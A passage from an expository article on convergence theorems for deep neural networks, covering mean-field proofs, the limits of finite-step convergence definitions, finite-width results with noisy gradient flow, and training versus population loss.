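$$-\varepsilon\sum_i\chi_i\,\varphi(h_i),$$

where $\chi_i$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ and $h_i$ is the neuron's pre-activation on that example. If this is zero for almost all neurons, linear independence forces every $\chi_i$ to be zero. The mean-field proofs instead use a large family of neurons to detect every possible error function.

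The features stay linearly independent because each pre-activation contains a Gaussian part from the initial weights. The covariance of this part equals the average products of the features in the layer below, so a combination of Gaussian parts can vanish only if the same combination of lower features does. The proof proceeds up through the layers, then forward in time. It covers smooth activation functions such as sigmoid, tanh and SiLU, but not ReLU. It also requires the training inputs to have nonzero inner products of different sizes, which is almost certain for inputs from a continuous distribution.

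The conclusion about the loss is weaker than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues define convergence as the weights not changing at all after some finite step. Gradient descent usually approaches a minimum in ever smaller steps without stopping. Independence at every finite step doesn't settle this case, because the features could become increasingly similar. Suppose two examples have derivatives 1 and −1, and features of mean square 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the last-layer weights move by about $1.4\,\varepsilon$ per step. With a correlation of 0.9999, they move by only $0.014\,\varepsilon$, although the errors are just as large. A theorem about gradual convergence would need to bound this similarity.

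Their experiments used four-layer networks with widths from 8 to 4,096, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. As the width grew, the features became less diverse under the mean-field scaling, and hardly changed under the standard and kernel scalings. Only μP let the features change while keeping them diverse. But ten images are an easy test, because ten features can stay independent with little diversity.

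### Speed, finite width and new data

None of these theorems for deep networks establishes how long training takes, and a guarantee for infinite time still allows very slow training. Petit and colleagues cite a result that gradient descent can take time exponential in the depth, even for a linear network with one neuron per layer.

For finite networks, Pham and Nguyen first let the step size go to zero, then let the widths go to infinity, and finally let the training time go to infinity. For any desired accuracy, some training time, width and step size bring the loss that close to its lowest value, but the theorem doesn't give these settings. It also doesn't guarantee that a network of fixed width gets that close if it trains long enough. We can't simply exchange the limits, because the bound on the distance between a finite network and the limit grows at least exponentially with training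 time. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer may also be unable to represent the target exactly.

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, prove a bound for finite width that holds at all times, but for a different training rule, which adds Gaussian noise to gradient flow and a penalty on the weights that matches the initial distribution. Under this rule, the expected training loss falls exponentially to a floor. Less noise lowers the floor but requires a wider network.

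The main tool is an inequality that bounds the probability of an event during training in terms of its probability at initialization. Let $\beta$ be the inverse temperature, which is large when there is little noise. With one choice of the inequality's free parameter, an event of initial probability $p$ has probability at most about $p^{1/(\beta+1)}$ at any later time, up to a factor that depends on the initial loss. For $\beta=99$, an initial probability of $10^{-1000}$ gives a bound of about $10^{-10}$, up to the same factor. The event to avoid is the tangent kernel losing its ability to correct some errors. The initial probability of this event falls rapidly as the network gets wider.

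This allows the weights to move far from their initial values, unlike many earlier proofs for finite networks. But Tsipory and colleagues apply the result to the standard and kernel parametrizations, not to the mean-field scaling. It therefore shows that guarantees for unlimited time are possible at finite width, but does not provide them for the mean-field limit.

The theorems also differ in which loss they concern. With fresh examples, the mean-field theorems concern the population loss, so they cover new data. If training reuses a finite set, they guarantee only a low training loss, but the convergence assumption becomes more plausible because a continuous function can fit any finite number of distinct inputs.

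Suppose we randomly shuffle the labels of the MNIST training images. The inputs still determine the labels in the training set, so if the other assumptions hold, the theorem predicts that the network will fit the shuffled labels perfectly. On new images, it would be right only about 10% of the time.
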